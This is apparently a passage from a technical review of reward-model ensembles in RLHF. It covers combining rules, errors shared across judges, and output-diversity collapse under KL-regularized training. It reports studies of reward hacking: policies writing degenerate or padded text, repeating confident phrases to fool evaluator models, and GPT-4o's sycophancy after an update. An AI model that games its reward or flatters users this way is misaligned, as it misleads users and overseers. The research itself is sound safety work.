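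If members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the expected score. That is about 0.2 points for a familiar answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 1.2 points for an unusual answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. The unusual answer therefore needs an expected score almost a point higher to win. Adding members makes the mean more precise, but it also increases the deduction from taking the minimum, which averages 1.54 standard deviations with ten members.

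The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean. With five independent normal errors of variance σ², the lowest score has a variance of 0.45σ², compared with 0.20σ² for the mean. The extra noise is worth accepting only if disagreement between the reward models helps to identify bad answers.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models, trained with different random seeds, correlated with the gold score. The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) on answers from the starting policy, but −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the two reward models. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning once a policy has begun to write strange text, but a disagreement penalty applied throughout training may mainly add noise while the answers are still ordinary.

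Researchers disagree about how cautious a rule should be. Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum because it is simple and is supported by work on other kinds of reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, no rule clearly beat the mean.

### Later tests with PPO and GRPO

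In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ensembles to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with PPO. They mainly wanted to test their own method, which penalises the policy for an internal change in its final layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that their method won against each alternative, as judged by GPT-4, so a lower figure means that the alternative did better.

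| Alternative | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| One reward model with KL penalty | 59 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 | 66 | 57 | 52 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59 | 64 | 49 | 40 |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model without a KL penalty. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, did better than the mean in seven of eight comparisons. The minimum did best on helpfulness and general instructions, and the variance penalty did best on summaries. A single reward model with a KL penalty did better than the mean on three of the four tasks, and far better than any ensemble on harmlessness. These comparisons are indirect, since Miao and colleagues did not compare the alternatives with one another.

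The results with a variant of GRPO were less favourable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three, and combined their scores as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Each ensemble member was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers.

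| | Starting policy | One reward model | Three with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

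On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model at every size. On general instructions it did better, but only because training against the single reward model had made the policy worse. The ensemble's penalty prevented this decline, but the policy ended up about where it had started.

The smallest policy's summaries had broken down, and one consisted largely of the word "help" repeated. Making the ensemble members as large as the single reward model did not solve the problem, and the win rate was then 5.9%. A separate judge, Gemma 3 27B, also ranked the ensemble's policy below the single reward model's, by 3.5% to 13.3%.

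Ono and colleagues used three ensemble members where Coste and colleagues usually used five, which may explain part of the difference between their findings. Most of the ensemble results come from single training runs, and Ono and colleagues used the ensemble as a baseline for their own proposed method. Even so, the ensemble's failure on summaries shows that a penalty for disagreement can leave a policy worse than it was before training.

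Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reward model. They calculate how much the reward head's weights would have to change to move an answer's score to the other side of its group's average, which would reverse the direction of GRPO's update for that answer. They then reduce the influence of answers that need only a small change, and reverse the influence of those that need the least. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, this raised the win rate on summaries to 60.0%. The method still needed a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when the KL weight was only 0.001.

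### Disagreement as a search signal

Developers can also use disagreement to improve the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, train an adversarial policy to find answers that one reward model overrates and another does not. If r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the other, the adversarial policy maximises

r₁(x,y) − λ · r₂(x,y)

with λ usually above 1, as long as r₁ is higher than the starting policy's average for that prompt. Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers with unusually high disagreement and pair each with an ordinary answer that r₁ rates above average. They label the ordinary answer as the better one, add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

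In a proxy-and-gold experiment, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while training a policy for too long against the same reward model produced successful attacks on only 8%. The attack also succeeded against three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, in more than 80% of attempts. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. Policies could train against the improved reward models for three times as many steps before showing signs of reward hacking.

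This search is poorly suited to finding errors that both reward models share. If both overrate an answer by c points, the adversarial policy's reward changes by (1 − λ)c, which is negative when λ is above 1. The search then steers away from examples that would expose a shared bias, such as when both models overrate long answers equally.

Disagreement can also help developers decide which answers people should label, an approach called active learning. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based method picks the pair on which the members' predicted preferences vary most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead sets upper and lower bounds on each answer's reward, at a multiple of the standard deviation above and below the ensemble's mean. A high upper bound can be a good reason to have an answer labelled,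 though it would be a poor reason to reward a policy for writing it. For reward models that score each step of a solution, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) finds that disagreement between heads works best when combined with a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own prediction.

Choosing examples this way may be no better than choosing them at random. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which active learning with reward-model ensembles did not beat random selection. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) offers similar evidence for DPO, using a method that selects prompts by the policy's uncertainty and then selects answers by the difference in their rewards.

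A developer can also get better judgements while the policy is training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the most uncertain pairs of answers to a stronger language model and uses its verdicts immediately in the policy update. An unusual answer is then judged again instead of being marked down automatically, which avoids some of the drawbacks of conservative scoring. But the method does not send the stronger model the pairs that the reward model judges confidently but wrongly.

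## Errors that every member shares

A rule for combining scores can only use the differences between them, so it cannot correct an error that every member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how often such errors survive in reward models trained on human preferences, and how much the members' origin matters.

### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times from scratch with different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights and which web text the model saw, because no run got through the whole corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task. They repeated this for models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

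They used this grid to compare two kinds of ensemble. The five members of a fine-tuning ensemble all come from the same pretraining run, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different one.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks, and learned to judge whether one text follows from another for the third.

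The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (0.6 points). They differed much more in which answer they ranked first. When two of the largest reward models each chose the best of the same 16 Reddit summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

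The table shows what happened when one of these reward models chose the best of 64 summaries and others scored its choice.

| Scored by | Average summary | Chosen summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain was only about three quarters as large when scored by reward models from other pretraining runs, so the remaining quarter was probably error that those models did not share. Reward models from the same run shared about half of that error. The 1.68 points may also include errors common to all 25 reward models, which this comparison cannot detect.

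Eisenstein and colleagues compared the ensembles using a still larger T5 reward model as the judge. When the best of 64 Reddit summaries was selected by mean score, the pretraining ensemble's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. On dialogue, with the best of 32 replies, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively. For the Reddit summaries, the choice of members mattered more than the combining rule. Even with its worst rule, the minimum, the pretraining ensemble won 88.3% of comparisons, more than the fine-tuning ensemble won with its best rule.

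PPO moves a policy much further from the reference model than best-of-n does, and the ensembles differed more under PPO. The next table shows the judge's scores for dialogue policies trained on the mean score of the smallest reward models.

| KL weight | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

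With one reward model, quality fell once the KL weight dropped below 0.1. With the pretraining ensemble, halving the weight to 0.05 improved the policy, but halving it again made it worse. With a single reward model of the largest size, quality dipped only slightly at the weakest penalty, and with ensembles of that size it kept rising.

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' answers above those of a single reward model, but its ratings showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as policies moved away from the reference model. The T5 judge had evidently learned some of the same errors as the reward models and gave higher scores to answers that contained them.

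### What the ensembles failed to stop

Two of the replies that Eisenstein and colleagues reproduce show when an ensemble helps and when it does not. One was off topic, and the ensemble reduced the error of a member that had scored it too highly. The other was long-winded and did not answer the user, but every member gave it a positive score, so the ensemble did too.

To look for shared errors more systematically, they read the outputs of trained policies, identified five ways the outputs had changed, and tracked each change during PPO. They trained on the mean score of a pretraining ensemble with 770 million parameters per member, and compared the result with policies trained on each member alone.

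In all three tasks, the policy trained on the ensemble changed in much the same way as the policies trained on single members. In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose from about 8% to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained, presumably because a summary that gives no figures cannot get one wrong.

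The preference data showed early signs of only some of these changes. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and more copying, and training amplified both preferences. But about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue replies were lists, so counting lists would have given no warning. Three of the five members still led their policies to write lists about half the time.

A change in style may not be an error, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people also like lists, and Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people to judge these outputs. The vague news summaries are a clearer failure because they leave out information a reader would want. On that task, ensembles improved only slightly on single reward models, and pretraining ensembles did no better than fine-tuning ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led its policy to the same simple strategy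 of writing less.

### Why members extrapolate alike

Earlier research on neural networks found that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes of training examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Small differences between members can change how they classify an example near the boundary, while far from the data they may all choose the same class even when little evidence supports it. Eisenstein and colleagues think that policy training moves answers into regions far from the reward models' training data, where all the models make the same mistake.

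Length is a simple example. Suppose the training data contain answers of 50 to 150 words, and the longer ones tend to be better. The data contain no 500-word answers, so they cannot show where the benefit ends. Reward models that learned from the same pairs and generalise in similar ways will probably all continue the trend.

The five members of Ensemble B, described earlier, add between 0.4 and 0.8 points for every 100 extra words. The mean score therefore overrates an answer by 0.12 points if it is 20 words too long, and by 1.8 points if it is 300 words too long. The standard deviation across members also grows, from 0.03 to 0.42, but subtracting one standard deviation would still leave more than three quarters of the length bias in place.

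A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so it eventually outweighs this bias. But with a weight of 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, the penalised score would keep rising until the answer was 3,000 words too long.

Other ways of estimating uncertainty may have the same weakness, including Monte Carlo dropout, which scores an answer several times with different units of the network switched off. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research into methods that account for how far an answer is from the training data.

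Shared errors also help to explain why these results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose synthetic labels contained only random mistakes. Random mistakes cause errors that differ between training runs, so an ensemble can reduce those errors. People's choices also contain consistent preferences that every member can learn. PaLM 2 had not learned from those choices, so it could expose some of the resulting errors.

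Coste and colleagues recorded reward and KL divergence over the course of a training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight until it had roughly converged. Training to rough convergence probably gave each policy more opportunity to find errors.

### How alike different language models err

An ensemble's members can differ much more than five runs of T5 do, since they can come from different companies and have different architectures and training data. Several groups have measured how much this reduces shared error. They mostly studied general language models that answer questions or judge text, but developers often build reward models from these.

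*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

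More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated that on HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they did so 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, accuracy had a smaller effect (5.0 points) than sharing a company (6.6 points) or an architecture (7.6 points).

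Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities, and c_exp is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree 65% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. A κ of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement.

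Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. Anyone building an ensemble therefore faces a trade-off, because the most accurate models are also likely to share the most errors.

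A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A reward model closely related to the policy, as in InstructGPT, may therefore be especially likely to overlook the policy's mistakes.

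Kohli, who found an effective number of about 2.2 for nine judges, also tested them on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The effective number was 2.0 on that benchmark. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best judge.

Agreement among these nine judges was much weaker evidence of a correct label than it appeared to be. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, all nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 examples, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

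Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most closely correlated pairs were all from different families. Better ways of weighting the votes did not help much either, and the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors.

Human panels did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per example from a pool of 100 annotators' labels. Since the annotators labelled the same examples as the models, tempting wrong answers cannot fully explain why the models' errors were so similar.

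Gorbett and colleagues show why lower correlation may do little to reduce shared error. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing each model's own error rate to 15% lowers it more, to 6.8%.

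The correlations in this example match the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs within a family (0.36) and across families (0.26). They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

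### Policies trained against panels

Measurements of fixed answers may understate the problem because a policy in training can search for answers that the whole panel overrates. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on school maths problems. They rewarded each solution with the log probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?", rather than checking the solution against a known answer.

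At first, the policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when training used the correct answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer excessively and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned reasoning patterns that most evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

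Averaging log probabilities is fairly cautious, since a single evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 1% lowers the mean by more than a point, but it was not cautious enough in this experiment. However, the conditions were harsher than in most RLHF, because one evaluator was the policy itself and the training objective had no KL penalty.

A shared error can also do damage without a collapse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Language models without an answer key judged the answers. An accepted answer earned one point, a rejected answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Yue and Vance made the judges strict because policies trained with lenient judges did not learn to abstain.

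The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that a policy could already name. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of these twelve answers. On questions outside the training set, the two policies trained on this vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training.

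The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time. To confirm that the verdicts on twelve training answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts at a milder setting and changed only those twelve. The Llama policy then refused 5% of the new questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

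Policies trained with strict judges refused to give answers they knew on about 26 of every 100 new questions. The rate was almost the same for policies trained with random rejections that abstained equally often. The two groups differed in which answers they refused, which the overall statistics did not show.

Yue and Vance also found that some errors spread much more than others. When a judge wrongly accepted one particular answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a whole category of questions spread widely, as did preferences about the form of an answer. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions.

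### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding another reward signal can also weaken one that is already working. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but they can favour replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

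Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 points and user ratings raise it by 0.9. In a weighted average, flattery increases the reward once user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight. The primary signal is right, so the two signals don't share an error. Averaging makes the reward worse because user ratings are strongly biased towards flattery.

The same error affected both training and testing. OpenAI's trials with small numbers of users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results looked good. Its other evaluations looked good too, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

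This is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI does not report a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

### What can expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so developers need outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab suggest using standards that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model, because two closely related language models may make the same mistake.

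Checkable answers are the most reliable evidence where they exist, and a few may be enough. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their maths experiment with the policy as its own evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

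The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were needed. If the evaluator has the correct answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9. If the evaluator doesn't have the correct answer, a response that raises the probability from 90% to 100% gains only 0.1. But these checks can only catch errors that occur on checkable problems. Checking maths answers may reveal that a reward model favours confident phrases, but it would not reveal that the model overrates long essays.

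For open-ended work, developers can ask people to compare the trained policy's answers with those of the reference model. They need new labels because the original preference data may contain few answers like the ones the policy now writes. Suppose Ensemble B gives an answer 1.8 extra points for being 300 words longer but no better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should then choose the longer answer 86% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, 100 comparisons are enough to expose the bias, because the standard error is only 5 percentage points.

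Such an average can hide an error that affects only one kind of prompt. Yue and Vance therefore recommend that, before training, developers test the judge on answers that are probably correct and count its rejections separately for each kind of prompt. After training, developers can also count the policy's refusals by kind of prompt.

Outside evidence can also help correct a shared error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators. The paper used data from some countries to estimate the shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the simulators' predictions for other countries, which reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129.

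New labels are less useful when the people giving them have the same bias as the reward model. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, since users in the trials liked the updated model. The expert testers were judging how the model ought to behave, and some noticed that something was wrong.

Members with different origins can provide a further check, especially if developers keep one of them out of training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models from other pretraining runs exposed about twice as much error in the chosen summaries as those from the same run. But models from different companies or families may still make the same errors, so developers should measure the correlation on labelled examples before choosing members. Kohli calculates that reducing the average correlation among the nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would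 raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5.

A reward source less similar to the existing judges may be more useful than another judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. Policies trained this way refused to give only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. In five of six tests, they did about as well as or better than policies trained with an answer key. In the sixth, the untrained policy was often confidently wrong, and training rewarded it for repeating those mistakes.

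## Why policy-gradient training narrows a model's outputs

Training a policy on any reward tends to make its answers more alike. If asked for a birthday poem twenty times, a reference model may write twenty clearly different poems, while the trained policy writes close variants of one. Some of this narrowing is useful because it removes bad answers. But the usual training objective also removes good answers, and would do so even with a perfect reward model.

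### What "collapse" can mean

Researchers use "collapse" for several failures with different causes. In the poem example, the answers to one prompt become alike, though each may be well written. This loss of output diversity is often called mode collapse. A policy can also repeat itself within a single answer, as one did in Coste and colleagues' experiment when it kept calling an airport a major hub. Degenerate text is output that no longer makes sense, such as the summary in Ono and colleagues' tests that consisted largely of the word "help". These failures can occur separately, since a policy may give the same flawless reply every time or a different unreadable string every time.

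Degenerate text can come from unstable training as well as from optimizing for a reward. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), researchers used DPO to train models to give feedback on essays. Their first settings made training unstable and produced malformed outputs, so they halved the learning rate and trained for one pass over the data instead of two.

Each common measure can mislead. In the table, an n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

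| Measure | What it captures | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | How many different word sequences appear in a set of answers, or within one answer | Counts rewordings of one idea as variety, and random strings even more so |
| Embedding distance | One minus the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings | Counts mistakes and off-topic answers as variety, and may miss a small but decisive change, such as a different number |
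| Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y) | How widely the policy spreads its probability | Rises with the number of phrasings, even if they all express one idea |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k answers is correct | Needs a way to check answers, and ignores how many different correct answers there are |

Distinct n-grams and entropy can both detect when a model repeats one phrase over and over, because the repeated text contains few different sequences and each next word is easy to predict. But unreadable strings can score as highly diverse on every measure except pass@k, so developers also need to read some of the outputs.

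Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. On creative-writing prompts, one version's wording became more varied (its distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories became more similar (their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

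If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/8, pass@256 falls short of 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁵, so a policy could go from twenty ways of solving the problem to one without changing its pass@256. The average over many problems can still fall if the policy stops solving some of them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with checkable answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of others were no longer solved, so a fall in pass@256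 doesn't prove that the policy learned nothing new.

### How a small gap in score becomes a near-certain choice

Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the expected reward, Σ π(y)r(y), which is the average score weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. This average can equal the highest score only if every answer the policy gives has that score. If one joke scores 2.0 and another 1.9, a policy that always tells the first averages 2.0, while a policy that alternates averages 1.95, and the objective has no other term to offset the difference.

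A KL penalty gives the policy a reason to keep some of the reference model's variety. Dividing the optimal probability of one answer by that of another cancels the constant Z(x) and leaves

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and Δr = 0.5, the policy gives the first answer 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04, the weight used in DeepSeekMath, the odds are about 270,000 to 1.

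Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 also means that 62% of people prefer the first answer. If the model is equally likely to give either answer before training, β = 1 reproduces this split, and any smaller β exaggerates it, even if the reward model has made no error.

When two answers have equal scores, the exponential equals one, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another with the same score, the optimal policy does too, at any value of β. Weakening the penalty to let the policy explore therefore doesn't make the rarer solution more likely relative to the more common one.

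A KL penalty formally prevents collapse, but it can still leave some answers with probabilities far too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. Yet at β = 0.001, a score gap of 0.1 between two answers changes their odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

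Length bias enters through the same exponent. If every 100 extra words add 0.6 points, as in Ensemble B after averaging, and Δq is the difference in true quality, the exponent becomes

(Δq + 0.6 · extra words/100)/β

Suppose a concise answer is 0.5 points better than one that is 100 words longer, and the reference model gives them equally often. Without length bias, the policy would choose the concise answer 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. With the bias, that share falls to 27%, or to 0.1% if the worse answer is 200 words longer. When the KL penalty is weak, the policy therefore concentrates on whichever answer the biased score favours.

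However, length bias alone does not necessarily make the answers alike. Suppose the reference model's answers are equally good and their lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 words. With the same bias and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answers are 150 words longer on average, but the standard deviation is still 50. A diversity measure could show no change, even though the shared error has shifted the whole length distribution upward.

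### A target that is already narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself usually specifies a narrow policy, so even perfect training would produce one. Developers often blame a loss of diversity on poor exploration or the type of KL penalty instead.

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, and researchers often expect it to preserve more variety. This expectation comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A language model can represent both peaks, so GX-Chen and colleagues ask which distribution is optimal under each objective.

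With reverse KL, it is the exponential formula above. With forward KL, the optimal policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a different distribution, but it also concentrates on the highest scores when β is small, and equal scores again leave the reference model's odds unchanged. Either type of penalty can allow several good answers or only one, depending on β, the scores and the reference model.

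When the rarer of two answers has a higher score, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer scored 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, and their log probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers are equally likely when β is (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. The policy favours the common answer if β is higher than this and the rare one if it is lower. With three or more good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

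Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all answers that score above a threshold. It picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model is most likely to give, and assigns every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

An answer one-ninth as likely as the anchor therefore gets a bonus of β log 9, or 0.22 points at β = 0.1. Putting this reward into the exponential formula cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally likely.

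GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. That objective's optimum would have kept the original odds, so the training process must have added to the narrowing. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

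They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts against a Skywork reward model, adding MARA to an algorithm like RLOO. RLOO is related to GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

| | Starting model | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a second reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
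| Distinct n-grams | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Functionally distinct answers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

The chat results are encouraging but much less clear than those on the number task. MARA did not restore the lost embedding distance, and the differences in the last row could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 0.25.

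MARA also depends heavily on the reward model being right about which answers are good. It raises the reward of answers that the reference model rarely gives, which reward models tend to score least reliably. MARA may also favour long answers. Each additional token makes an answer less probable under the reference model, so a long answer that passes the threshold usually gets a larger bonus than a short one. If the reward model overrates length, long answers will also pass the threshold more easily.

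### Frequent answers get larger updates

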